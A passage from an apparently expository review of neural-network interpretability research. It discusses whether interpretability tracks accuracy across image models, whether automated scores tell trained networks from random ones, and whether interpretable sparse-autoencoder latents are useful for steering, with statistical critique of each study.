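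Bau and colleagues compared trained networks and found some sign of a positive relationship between capability and interpretability. ResNet had the most concept detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better at a new task, recognising actions in photographs. But the networks trained on human labels formed one cluster and those trained without them formed another, so the labels may account for both the detectors and the accuracy.

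Counting detectors also favours wide layers. A layer of 2,000 units in which a tenth match a concept has 200 detectors, more than the 125 in a layer of 250 units in which half do. Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplified the layers after it. The number of detectors rose sharply, but accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Adding batch normalisation raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but made the units significantly less interpretable.

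### From nine models to 835

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues avoided both the list of concepts and the counting problem by testing people on randomly chosen units. The nine image models they studied ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Their accuracy on ImageNet ran from roughly 60 to 85 per cent.

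Interpretability varied far less. People shown real images as references chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability, and no model scored higher than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. When the references were synthetic images generated to activate a unit strongly, people scored lower on more accurate models.

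Nine models can't reveal much about a trend, and testing people on every unit of hundreds of models would cost more than a billion dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look to people. Let $E^+$ be the reference images that activate a unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new images, of which $q^+$ is the right answer, and let $s$ be the average similarity between a new image and a set of references. The method calculates:

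$$D = [s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)] - [s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)]$$

The method converts $D$ into a probability of choosing correctly and averages this over 20 trials to get the unit's score. The scores correlated with human results at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole-model averages. The method also predicted the results of a further experiment with 236 people, who did worst on the units it had rated hardest and best on those it had rated easiest.

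Average interpretability scores for 835 models, covering more than 70 million units, ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to score lower. The correlation was moderate, at −0.54, and accounts for a little under 30 per cent of the variation between models. Much of the difference came from the least interpretable units. The best units scored about equally well in every model, but some models had a large group that scored barely above chance.

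The same pattern appeared within a single model. The average interpretability score of a ResNet-50 jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training images, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue (a colour that makes a fish more likely), and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

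This is the largest comparison of models, but it is less decisive than one might expect from 835 data points. Almost all the models came from one software library, and many share an architecture or a training method. The score also automates a test that people can pass for the wrong reason.

### Choosing by elimination

Suppose that corn appears in every image that weakly activates a unit. If one of the two new images shows corn, a participant can reject it and choose the other without knowing what the unit detects. Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment to measure how much this strategy helps. They repeated the 2023 test on two of its models but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation ranking, the 25,000th of 50,000. Those images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have been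 right half the time.

They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a model that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words). Both results were significantly above 50 per cent. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original test, with 83 per cent to ViT-B/32's 80. Relative to these baselines, however, ResNet-50 gained 23 points and ViT-B/32 gained about 27, which reversed the ranking.

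The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. If we instead measure the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, the two models are practically level, with ResNet-50 at (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5 per cent, and ViT-B/32 at (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), or 56.9 per cent. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust small differences in the original test, but only weak reason to think that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

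Elimination can inflate the automated score too. Suppose both new images have a similarity of 0.3 to the strongly activating references, so those references don't help choose between them. If the right answer has a similarity of 0.2 to the weakly activating references and the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.6, then $D$ = (0.3 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.4. The method favours the right answer only because the wrong one looks more like the weakly activating references.

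In this one pair, the older convolutional network gained more from elimination than the newer transformer. If that is generally true, part of the negative trend across the 835 models could be an artifact of the test, but two models are too few to tell.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues designed their own study to remove this shortcut. They compared SAE latents from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from human labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text. All six models are the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

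The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed checks on their attention and understanding. Some did the pointing task and others wrote descriptions. These were the median scores, except for confidence, which is an average on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Training | Pointing | Fit of description to images | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
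| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The differences in description fit look tiny because scores ranged only from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature averaged 0.19. On all three tests of understanding, every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size. DINOv2 inspired the most confidence but came last on two of the three tests.

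Some details of the ranking depend on how the experimenters located each feature. When they rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. SAE quality seems to matter less. When the experimenters trained a second SAE from a different random start, 50 to 84 per cent of latents reappeared, depending on the model. Counting only those latents changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

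The pointing score doesn't put every model on quite the same scale, either. A click on a pixel of average activation earns 0.5, but that isn't what random clicking earns. If the average activation falls at percentile rank $m$, written as a fraction, a random click lands below it with probability $m$ and earns 0.25 on average, or lands above it and earns 0.75 on average. The expected score is:

$$0.25m + 0.75(1 - m) = 0.75 - 0.5m$$

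Guessing scores 0.40 when $m$ = 0.7 and 0.30 when $m$ = 0.9. Features that activate in a small part of an image usually have a high $m$, so guessing scores lower on them. This bias lowers the scores of models with concentrated features, but those models still did best.

### What tracks interpretability across the six

Colin and colleagues correlated the three scores with performance on three tasks. One was ImageNet classification. Another was segmentation, in which a model labels every part of a scene, and the third was grouping, in which it works out which patches belong to the same object. They also tested several properties of the models' features and representations, two of which gave strong correlations:

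| Compared with | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of activation | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse agreement with human similarity judgements | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

None of the nine correlations with performance was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal" to performance. That is too strong. With $n$ models, the usual test of a correlation $r$ calculates:

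$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.81 in either direction ($|t| > 2.78$) to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation across all models of this kind were −0.5, a study of six would miss it about five times in six. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the −0.48 for classification and pointing runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes the −0.54 from the 835 models.

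Seven of the nine estimates are negative, and the strongest, −0.77, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). The estimates are not independent, because they come from the same six models and the three interpretability scores correlate with each other at 0.80 or more. Still, they are at least as consistent with a moderate trade-off as with no relationship, and they make a strong positive relationship between interpretability and classification or segmentation performance unlikely.

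The positive results warrant similar caution. Including the analyses in the appendices, Colin and colleagues tested 11 properties against three scores, and seven of the 33 tests were significant. If the properties and scores were unrelated, we would expect one or two significant results by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0015. Only the correlation between locality and description fit is significant at that threshold.

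The study labels its coefficients as Spearman correlations, but most of the reported figures, including 0.99 and 0.91, can't be rank correlations of six untied scores. Those can only take values spaced 2/35 (about 0.057) apart, the highest being 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83. The reported figures are probably ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which a single extreme model can change substantially. An exact rank test would also require a higher correlation for significance, 0.886.

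Locality measures how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a few pixels. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels it is:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A four-pixel heatmap of (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. A more concentrated heatmap might make a feature easier to interpret. People can point to and name the beak when a feature activates on a bird's beak, but when it activates across half the picture, they have to guess what the active areas have in common.

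Cropping might explain part of the near-perfect correlation with description fit. The experimenters compared each description with small crops around the point of strongest activation, which show most of a concentrated feature but only a fraction of a diffuse one. However, scoring the descriptions against full images left the models in almost the same order, so cropping can't be the main reason for the correlation.

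A more serious difficulty is that Zimmermann and colleagues tested for the same relationship in 2023 and found that units with a concentrated peak of activation were not reliably easier to interpret. They compared individual units rather than model averages, so both results could be right. Models with more local features might also differ in some other way that makes their features easier to understand.

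Colin and colleagues compared models' representations with human similarity judgements. For coarse distinctions, such as those between a buffalo, a spider and grass, models that agreed more with people had more interpretable features on one dataset, THINGS. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 but not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, showed no clear relationship with interpretability. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to separate the effect of coarse agreement from that of locality.

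The gap between ViT-B and the foundation models may also reflect how the models learned more than how capable they are. Training a model to sort images into categories chosen by people directly encourages features that match those categories. The study examined features from near the end of each network, where they should match best.

### A score that rises with accuracy

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*. They examined 14 trained image models from four families (ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin) and asked how much of a model's accuracy remains when a classifier can use only human-understandable concepts.

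They first built a library of concepts for each task, either from patches of images or from phrases written by GPT-3. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's final representation. They then set the concepts that were weakest in each image to zero, trained a simple classifier on the rest, and divided its accuracy by that of a classifier with access to the full representation. The final score averages this ratio over every value of $s$, the share of concepts removed:

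$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts}(s)}{\text{accuracy from full representation}}\, ds$$

If a model is 80 per cent accurate with its full representation and 60 per cent accurate with half the concepts, the ratio at that point is 0.75. More accurate models had higher scores on ImageNet and three other datasets. On ImageNet, this held for all four ways of building the library. The trend was clearest within a family of models, such as ResNets of different depths, and less consistent between families.

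This is evidence that better representations preserve more of their useful information when reduced to a list of named concepts, but weaker evidence that they are more interpretable. If a model separates its classes well, many different sets of directions will keep them apart, whether or not the directions mean anything to people. The score has no baseline for how much accuracy meaningless directions would preserve. Some concepts, such as "a sandpiper", are also close to class labels, so a model can score well simply by being good at the task.

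A network can score highly without being interpretable. Shen and colleagues found that barely trained networks score highly because their accuracy is similarly low with the full representation and with concepts alone. For example, a network that is right 2 per cent of the time either way has a perfect ratio. The researchers don't consider this a problem for fully trained models, which the score is meant for.

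Later in training, the score rose with accuracy, including in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tracked the same architecture on the same images and found that its units became less interpretable after the first epoch. The two results are compatible because, as a network improves, its final layer may carry more information about nameable concepts while its individual units become harder to interpret. Whether the network has become more interpretable depends on whether an observer wants to extract known concepts from it or understand its individual units.

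### Language models

There is much less evidence about size for language models. When OpenAI introduced automated explanations in 2023, it tested them on models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their lecture notes on that work, that explanation scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. Scores also fall from earlier to later layers, and OpenAI suggests that larger models may score badly because their later layers are harder to explain.

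These scores depend on the explainer as well as the model being explained. GPT-4 wrote the best automatic explanations, but they were worse than those written by people, and scores rose when a more capable model did the explaining. A larger model may therefore have neurons that a better explainer could describe. The comparison between models also uses neurons, which are often polysemantic in language models. In one layer, neurons scored 0.147 on average, while directions found by searching for ones that were easy to explain scored 0.718. Low scores for neurons therefore don't show that a layer lacks describable features.

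SAEs avoid part of this problem, and researchers have used them to extract interpretable features from much larger language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But finding many interpretable features in a large model doesn't show whether they make up a larger or smaller share of its computation than in a small model. A fair comparison would also have to match the dictionaries to the models, because one large enough for a small model may leave out much more of a large one.

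### Olah's conjecture

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested that interpretability falls, rises, and then falls again as models become more capable. As Evan Hubinger (2019) describes this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused approximations. Interpretability then rises as models become able to form clear concepts like those people use. For example, Olah considers InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) more interpretable than AlexNet. Beyond roughly human-level performance, interpretability falls again as models move on to concepts that are still clear but alien to people.

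Olah has since played the idea down. In a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he describes the curve as a vague intuition that he drew for a talk in about 2017, based on informal observations of image models. A digit classifier with no hidden layer was easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer was very hard, and larger networks gradually became easier. He lists other possible explanations, including overfitting, differences in superposition and quirks of vision models. In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objects that one-layer language transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Defenders of the curve could reply that these models belong with the simple ones at its start.

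The data on image models fit parts of the curve. Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors in GoogLeNet than in AlexNet, and among the 835 models, the more accurate ones tended to be less interpretable than GoogLeNet. If GoogLeNet is near the peak, this could be the curve's final decline. Colin and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that foundation models may have learned "superhuman" features. ResNet-50's training fits the curve less well, because its units were most interpretable after one epoch, long before the network reached full accuracy.

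None of these tests can distinguish an alien concept from a confused one, because people fail to recognise either. Reproducibility may be a clue, since a clear concept should turn up again when researchers repeat the search. In the study by Colin and colleagues, 84 per cent of DINOv2's latents and 77 per cent of SigLIP's reappeared in a second SAE, compared with 50 per cent of CLIP's. Yet people were much worse at pointing to the features of DINOv2 and SigLIP than to those of CLIP. Olah's conjecture would predict this if DINOv2 and SigLIP had moved on to clear but alien concepts. But each pair of SAEs learned from the same network's activations, so a confused feature that the network uses consistently could reappear just as reliably.

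## Do interpretability scores tell trained networks from untrained ones?

Almost all the models compared so far were trained, so their scores can't show how much of a network's interpretability comes from training. An untrained network has random weights, and its answers are no better than guesses. If interpretability is a sign of competence, such a network should score badly. Researchers can check this for any score by applying it to a random network as well as a trained one. This random-network baseline matters because the text or images a network receives might make its features look interpretable whatever the network has learned.

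### Five versions of one model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

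- the trained model
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training
- a re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the trained weights in each matrix
- a re-randomised model that keeps its trained embeddings
- a control with all its trained weights but meaningless input, because fresh random numbers replace a token's embedding every time the token occurs

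They trained SAEs on each version, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They then sampled 100 latents per SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one. To score a description, they had the same model use it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

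In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions scored about the same at every layer tested, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues show the overall results only as graphs, but they print scores for individual latents. The 16 from the trained model average 0.85, the 16 from each re-randomised model average 0.87, and those from the control average 0.49. Each average has a standard error of about 0.03 or less, so the random models' small lead could be due to chance.

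The gap was wider in small models, because random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues (2023), who studied one-layer transformers, found that automated scores did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size for every version except the control. They suspect this is because bigger models had bigger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific and so easier to describe.

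SAEs trained on a billion tokens gave similar results to those trained on 100 million. A much cruder SAE for Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time, reconstructed the activations far less well, but its latents scored about as highly.

### Why random networks score well

Multiplying a layer's activations by random weights moves its features but need not destroy them. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ records which features are present. After a layer multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$:

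$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The features' new directions are the columns of $WD$, but $z$ is unchanged. In the earlier example, a two-unit layer stores a snout as (1, 0), red as (0, 1) and a curve as (0, −1). If $W$ turns any $(a, b)$ into $(2a + b, b - a)$, the three directions become (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). An SAE trained on the new activations can find these directions as easily as the old ones.

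The simplest features for a language model to carry forward are the tokens themselves. Even a random embedding gives "vegetables" the same numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. One such latent, from layer 24 of a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, scored 0.96. The control confirms that this consistency matters, because its scores fall to chance when tokens have no fixed embedding, even though its weights are trained. The scores therefore depend more on the structure of the input than on whether the network has learned anything.

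Random layers may also add structure. Heap and colleagues fed a small random network two kinds of artificial data, one built from sparse features and the other plain noise. The inputs differed greatly in how well an SAE could reconstruct them with few active latents, but the network's outputs differed much less. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

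The scoring method can also give a high score to a latent that responds to several unrelated things. One latent from a random model scored 0.915 with a description that listed "core, literature, meals, and fog", words with nothing obvious in common. A judge can use such a list to predict activations even though the latent is polysemantic. Another latent from a random model scored 0.946 with the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", although all five passages printed with it contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". Either the latent also responds to something those passages don't show, or the judge succeeded without help from the description.

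### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that were partly random. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values. In the second, the decoder was trained, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder directions and learned only its thresholds and decoder.

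Besides interpretability, they measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE reproduced. They also tested how well its best single latent predicted a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review (guessing earns 0.5). A third test transferred latent values between tokens to edit a fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. These are the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

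| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90, and the one with a nearly random decoder had 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

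Saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs overstates the result. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on predicting concepts and editing facts. The other 19 are weak evidence of equality because there were only three training runs per SAE.

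Some of the close results on editing also reflect a weakness of the test. Its score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a random decoder scored 0.49 despite explaining none of the variance, and the fully trained version scored 0.53, so neither was much use for editing.

The nearly random decoder is less random than it sounds, too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions starting within the permitted range of a given feature is below 1 in $10^{315}$. But a direction can learn part of a feature without reaching it. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the rule permits:

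$$d = 0.8r + 0.6f$$

This has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder can learn a lot.

The random encoder is the most informative baseline for interpretability scores, because these scores depend on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. In the other two kinds of SAE, the encoder could be trained freely, so latents could learn to activate in interpretable patterns regardless of the decoder. Together with Heap and colleagues' result, this suggests that a high average score depends more on training the encoder than on training the network. However, the two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

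Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is stronger evidence against SAEs, although it used artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four designs of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its latents don't correspond to the features that produced those activations.

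### Tests that do separate trained from random

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the random-network comparison with their own benchmark, using SAEs trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after training. The trained model's SAEs were clearly better at matching single latents to labelled concepts and at removing an unwanted association from a classifier, such as the use of gender to guess a person's profession. They were only slightly better on automated interpretability. The scoring method may hide some of the difference, since a judge who always answers "no" would still score 0.71.

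The random model scored better on one metric, which measures how much removing the latents for one concept harms the detection of that concept but not of others. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the classifiers for the random model were less accurate to begin with.

A random network retains a surprising amount of information even about labelled concepts. A classifier that used all of the layer's activations was 94 per cent accurate with the trained model and 84 per cent with the random one. The words in a text partly identify its topic, language or profession, so a network that merely passes the words along can support a good classifier. The 10-point gap is a better guide to what training added than the 94 per cent.

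The choice of data also matters. Heap and colleagues review a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its rare items, words, already carry meaning. A useful chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, may not correspond to any rare item in the record of a game.

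In vision, training changes what features respond to more than it changes whether people can interpret them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compared trained and untrained versions of a ResNet-50 that classifies small photographs. In both, clusters of activations were more interpretable than single neurons, so training did not create that advantage. The experimenters then tried to predict which new image would activate a neuron or cluster by comparing new images with those that activated it strongly. Similarity of colour worked best for the untrained network, but after training, colour mattered less and sharing a class label mattered more.

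### Measuring abstractness

A score that took account of abstractness might therefore succeed where average interpretability fails. Heap and colleagues tried a simple version for language models, the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens. It is zero if a latent responds to only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. These are averages for the latents they print from Pythia-6.9B, four for each entry:

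| Version | Entropy in layers 0 and 4 | Entropy in layers 24 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Control | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Four latents are a small sample, but the full samples follow the same pattern. Latents in later layers of the trained model respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas, but those in the random models don't.

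Entropy alone can't distinguish the trained model, because the control's latents all have high entropy. They respond to many tokens for no reason anyone can describe. The trained model differs in having some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. Among the printed latents, 4 of the 16 from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, compared with none of the 48 from the other three versions. These cut-offs suit this small sample and would need testing on another.

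Entropy is also a crude measure of abstractness, because it reflects the variety of tokens that activate a latent rather than the concept they express. A latent for "bank" in the financial sense would score close to zero, although the model must use context to tell it from a river bank. A latent for "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" would score higher despite being simpler. For vision models, matching features to class labels has a different drawback, because it partly tests whether the network learned its task.

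Separating trained networks from random ones is easy, since a simple accuracy test would do it. An interpretability score could do the same and still fail to rank trained models by competence. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is not evidence of competence without a baseline to compare it with. It doesn't rule out a correlation between interpretability and competence among trained models.

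A single latent is evidence of learning only if a random network would be unlikely to produce one like it. In layer 4 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, a latent for the word "black" scored 0.993, but this is no evidence of learning, because a latent for the ampersand scored a perfect 1 in a re-randomised model. A latent in layer 20 that responds to parts of many different surnames, with a score of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.64, is better evidence. Interpretability scores also don't measure whether a latent is useful to the model. The trained model may still rely on its latent for "black" to predict the next word, whereas the random model gets no such benefit from its ampersand latent.

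## Are the most interpretable sparse features the ones that change a model's output?

Researchers test whether a model relies on a latent by ablating it or steering with it and measuring how the output changes. If interpretable latents are the ones a model relies on, changing them should affect the output more than changing other latents does, or at least affect it in ways that match their descriptions.

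### Ninety sparse autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on the residual stream near the middle of its model. The architectures differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. ReLU SAEs use a penalty, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, while Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates.

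To measure interpretability, Wang and colleagues used the 14-passage test from *SAEBench* and averaged the scores of 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. To measure steering, they used a benchmark called AxBench. They steered the model with one latent at a time as it responded to ten instructions, and a language model rated the responses 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether they contained the concept in the latent's description ($C$), whether they were relevant to the instruction ($I$), and whether they were fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

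$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a response that repeats "cake" over and over scores 0 however well it expresses the concept. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. For each latent, the experimenters used five of the instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and the other five to calculate the score.

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's coefficient between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Steering was poor overall, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2 for the three models.

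This compares whole SAEs, so it can't show that the more interpretable latents within an SAE steer better. Both scores also depend on the latent's description. If the description is wrong, the judge will fail to predict when the latent activates, and will also look for the wrong concept in the steered text. One latent's description was "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which is little help in either test. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how good the descriptions were.

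### Matching the autoencoders

To reduce confounding, Wang and colleagues sorted the SAEs into groups that had the same sparsity, architecture or language model and calculated Kendall's coefficient within each group:

| Shared property | SAEs | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 active latents | 15 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| About 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.074 |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.382 |
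| About 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.367 |
| About 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 0.284 |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 0.848 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.071 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.258 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.039 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 0.098 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.017 |

They describe this as varying one design choice while holding the others fixed, but each group in the table fixes one property and lets the other two vary. The 18 JumpReLU SAEs, for example, cover all three language models and all six levels of sparsity. A fully matched comparison would use just the six JumpReLU SAEs for Qwen-2.5-3B, which differ only in sparsity. The grouping therefore reduces confounding but doesn't remove it.

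The correlation between interpretability and steering scores averages 0.33 when calculated separately for each of the three language models. This is slightly above the overall figure, so differences between the models did not create the correlation. Sparsity is a more likely confounder. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average coefficient falls to 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Sparser SAEs tended to have more interpretable latents, and if they were also better for steering, the two scores would correlate somewhat even if neither affected the other.

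The coefficient also falls from 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs to around or below zero among the densest. The negative values, including the one for Gated SAEs, could easily be due to chance. They are evidence against a strong positive relationship in those groups, but not evidence that interpretable SAEs are worse for steering. With 14 tests, a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036, and only the sparsest group and Qwen-2.5-3B have p-values below it.

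### Choosing latents by their effect

Many latents have little effect on the output at all, so Wang and colleagues looked for a quick way to find the ones that do. They gave the model a neutral opening, "From my experience,", amplified one latent by a factor of 10, and measured the change in:

$$C = -\log p_{max}$$

where $p_{max}$ is the probability of the likeliest next token. If amplifying a latent raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $C$ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction, tried several cut-offs and kept the best set for each SAE. Average steering scores more than doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma-2-9B. Some of the increase may come from picking the best of several sets.

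They then recalculated Kendall's coefficient and found −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. They conclude that, for the most effective latents, interpretability is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental".

Choosing latents with large effects could also make the correlation disappear simply by narrowing the range of effects. Suppose six latents, in order of increasing interpretability, have effects of 1, 3, 2, 5, 6 and 4. Kendall's coefficient is 0.6 for all six but −0.33 for the three with the largest effects (5, 6 and 4). The correlation came from the contrast between weak and strong latents, and the selection removed the weak ones. In a simple statistical model, halving the spread of effects would roughly halve a correlation as weak as the observed one, so the narrowing would have to be severe to eliminate it.

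But the second coefficient measures something different from the first, so it doesn't directly test either explanation. It compares an SAE's original interpretability score, averaged over the random sample of latents, with the percentage by which selection improved its steering score. It doesn't use the interpretability of the chosen latents or their steering scores. If selection had doubled every SAE's steering score, the SAEs would have stayed in the same order, so the correlation of 0.30 would not have changed. But the percentage gain would have been the same for every SAE, and therefore unrelated to interpretability.

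For the same absolute gain, the percentage gain is also larger for SAEs with low starting scores. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.30. The first is still better for steering, but its gain is 100 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for the second. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it doesn't show whether interpretability predicts steering among the selected latents. Testing that would require scoring each selected latent on both measures and allowing for the narrower range of scores.

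### What activates a latent and what it does

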